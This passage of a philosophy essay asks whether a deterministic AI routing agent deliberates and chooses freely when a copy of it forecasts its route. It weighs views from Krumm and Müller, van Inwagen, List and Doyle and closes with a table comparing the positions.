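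Krumm and Müller think John "may rightly be worried" if the simulation reached his decision by completely unrelated means. But a simple forecast that ignores someone's reasons can succeed even when those reasons matter. Lloyd's wife didn't need to simulate his thoughts about the menu, but he presumably ordered the chile rellenos because he liked them. A better test is to change the reasons while leaving the simple predictor's evidence the same. If the tunnel toll triples and the agent still takes the tunnel, as the dispatcher's watch predicts, the agent's reasoning about tolls may well have no effect on its choice. If the agent switches to the bridge, the watch was a good predictor only on mornings with ordinary tolls.

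Krumm and Müller conjecture that, for most programs, any universal computer that reproduces the program's outputs must go through something like the program's own steps, however long it takes. They call this *computational sourcehood*, but they haven't proved that it is typical, and it is hard even to define. A computer could encrypt most of its memory while it ran the program, so a simple inspection wouldn't reveal the steps. But if the inspection may include complicated calculations, even a machine that only counts 1, 2, 3 would seem to contain every program's steps, because the inspector could calculate them from the count.

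These difficulties don't affect the routing agent's copy, because it runs the same code. They would matter if the dispatcher instead used a neural network trained on the agent's past routes. It could be very hard to tell whether the network had learned to weigh tolls and traffic as the agent does or relied on some shortcut.

### Whether its openness is only ignorance

Another argument is that the agent never has two options. Anyone who worked through its code and file would see that it could only take the tunnel, so both routes seem possible to the agent only because it hasn't finished its calculation.

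Deliberation-compatibilists can accept all of this. If the agent has beliefs at all, it can meet Pereboom's openness and efficacy conditions while the forecast is sealed. Its ignorance of what it will do ends when it decides, but that is hardly a defect in its deliberation.

Libertarians hold that people have free will and that free will requires choices that the past doesn't determine, so they will deny that the routing agent chooses freely. They would say the same about a deterministic agent that nobody had copied, so the copy adds nothing to their case. They can still accept that the agent *deliberates*. On van Inwagen's view, someone who deliberates believes that she can take each of her options. If the agent had that belief, it might be deliberating even though the belief was false.

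Suppose the company replaced the agent's pseudo-random number generator with a quantum device whose output was truly random. The copy would have its own device, so it might choose a different route and could no longer forecast the agent reliably. But the agent would weigh the tolls and the traffic just as before, and it would be strange if the new device turned mere calculation into deliberation. As Lloyd points out, people usually toss a coin when they can't make a decision themselves, and the toss then determines what they do. A libertarian could reply that indeterminism is necessary for deliberation but not sufficient, because it must also occur in the right place. She would then have to explain where that is and why deliberation requires indeterminism there.

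List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, agrees with libertarians that free will requires alternative possibilities, but he thinks that a deterministic program can have them. He proposes three conditions for free will:

- The system is an intentional agent, which acts on something like beliefs and goals.
- It has alternatives to choose from.
- Its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

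He thinks we have good evidence that a system meets these conditions if we can't explain its behaviour well without assuming that it does.

List's argument about alternatives depends on the level at which we describe a system. We might say that the routing agent has read the tolls, wants the van to arrive on time and hasn't chosen yet. This description leaves out the random seed and almost everything else in the machine's memory. Suppose 1,000 detailed states of the machine fit it, and 640 of them lead to the tunnel and 360 to the bridge. The description of the agent's beliefs and goals then allows both routes, even though each detailed state allows only one. List thinks the alternatives at the level of beliefs and goals are the ones that matter for free will, because that is the level at which we explain choices.

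Although we find these two possibilities by ignoring the details, they don't depend on what anyone knows. Even if the dispatcher knew every digit in the machine's memory, the agent's beliefs and goals would still be compatible with either route. This kind of openness is therefore different from both epistemic and metaphysical openness.

The harder case for List is a one-sided choice. Suppose the tunnel is both faster and cheaper, and all 1,000 detailed states lead to it. Even the description of the agent's beliefs and goals now seems to allow only one route. Yet List thinks people have alternatives in such cases. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he thinks he could still choose otherwise. He also thinks that Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "I can do no other", had a genuine choice but wasn't prepared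 to abandon his values.

List's alternatives therefore seem to depend less on what the description leaves out than on explaining the agent's action as a choice it made by evaluating several options. This view is more plausible, since a choice with an obvious answer is still a choice. But it also brings List closer to the compatibilists who say only that the agent would have taken the bridge if it had judged the bridge better.

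On either reading, predictability does not threaten deliberation. A dispatcher who sees the copy's output, the word "tunnel", on his screen can predict the agent's choice but cannot explain it. To do that, he would still have to mention the tolls and the deadline.

List doesn't think every program that compares options has free will. A simple chess program evaluates possible moves and picks the best, but we can describe it just as well as a fixed rule that assigns a move to each position. A routing agent that used an ordinary shortest-path algorithm would presumably lack free will for the same reason. One built around a language model might have it, if nobody could give a workable explanation of its choices without mentioning beliefs and goals. That wouldn't show that it deliberates, because List allows an agent with free will to evaluate its options quickly and instinctively.

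In *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability*, Doyle (2022) argues that free will requires unpredictability. He points out that when we ask whether a person can do otherwise, we need to know "other than what?" Before the person chooses, they can only depart from an expectation of what they will do. Doyle therefore counts people as free if they can surprise even Laplace's all-knowing intelligence. He thinks they very likely can, because people have the features that make some computations undecidable.

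But undecidability is about what a system will *ever* do, given unlimited time, so it doesn't stop Laplace's intelligence from calculating step by step what a deterministic system will do in the next minute. The routing agent therefore fails Doyle's test, and so, it seems, would a deterministic person with a deadline. This result and List's restaurant example are both good reasons to doubt that the test captures what people want from free will.

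### Which run makes the decision

A final worry is that the copy has already made the decision by 8:00:06, so the agent merely repeats it.

Finishing first can't be what makes a run the one that decides. Nobody would say that the agent decides and the copy merely repeats the decision if the copy runs on a slower machine and finishes at noon, but that these roles reverse if the copy runs on a faster machine. The same question arises about John's simulation whether it finishes before or after breakfast.

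Suppose the forecast is sealed and a fault makes the copy print "bridge". The forecast will be wrong, and the van will still go through the tunnel. If the fault instead makes the agent print "bridge", the van will cross the bridge. The van's route therefore depends on the agent's run, not the copy's. The two runs usually agree because they have the same code and file, not because one influences the other.

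If the agent deliberates, it is hard to deny that the copy does too, since it takes the same steps for the same reasons. A person might similarly vote in what she thinks is a real election when nobody will count her ballot. She still deliberates and decides how to vote, even though her decision doesn't affect the result. The copy also decides on a route, but its decision doesn't control the van. If the company sent the van into the tunnel at 8:00:06 because of the copy's answer, the copy's decision would control the van.

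One could also say that there is only one decision, which belongs to the program and occurs on two machines. Krumm and Müller suggest something like this when they identify John with the relevant abstract elements of the processes in his brain, which the simulation also contains. List likewise attributes free will to the whole system that a computer implements rather than to the computer. Counting decisions this way is natural when copies play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, because each has to consider what the other will do. But it doesn't make the agent's deliberation any less genuine, since the agent and its copy would then be the same decision-maker.

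If the dispatcher discloses the copy's answer, a fault in the copy can also change the van's route. An agent that accepts the answer without question leaves the decision to its copy, but one that weighs it with other evidence still makes the decision itself. If the agent itself starts the copy, the copy's work can be part of the agent's own deliberation, much as calculations on paper can be part of a person's.

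Most philosophers who defend the main positions wrote about people, but their views have fairly clear implications for the three set-ups. The table assumes that the agent has beliefs and makes decisions in the ordinary sense, and that in the third set-up its copy doesn't start another copy.

| Position | Sealed forecast | Disclosed forecast | Agent runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginet: nobody can decide what they already know they will do | It can decide | It can't decide if the message lets it know its route | It can't decide if the copy's answer lets it know its route |
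| Pereboom: a deliberator must not be certain of her choice or treat it as settled | It can deliberate | It can deliberate if it still regards both routes as open | It can deliberate if it still regards both routes as open |
| Hieronymi: certainty doesn't prevent a decision that still depends on the decider | It can decide | It can decide, even if it is certain | It can decide, even if it is certain |
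| Van Inwagen: a deliberator believes she can take each option, which determinism rules out | It can deliberate only with a false belief | It can deliberate only with a false belief | It can deliberate only with a false belief |
| List: alternatives are real if a good explanation of the agent's behaviour requires them | It has a real choice if it meets his conditions | The same, even if the forecast is right | The same, even if the forecast is right |
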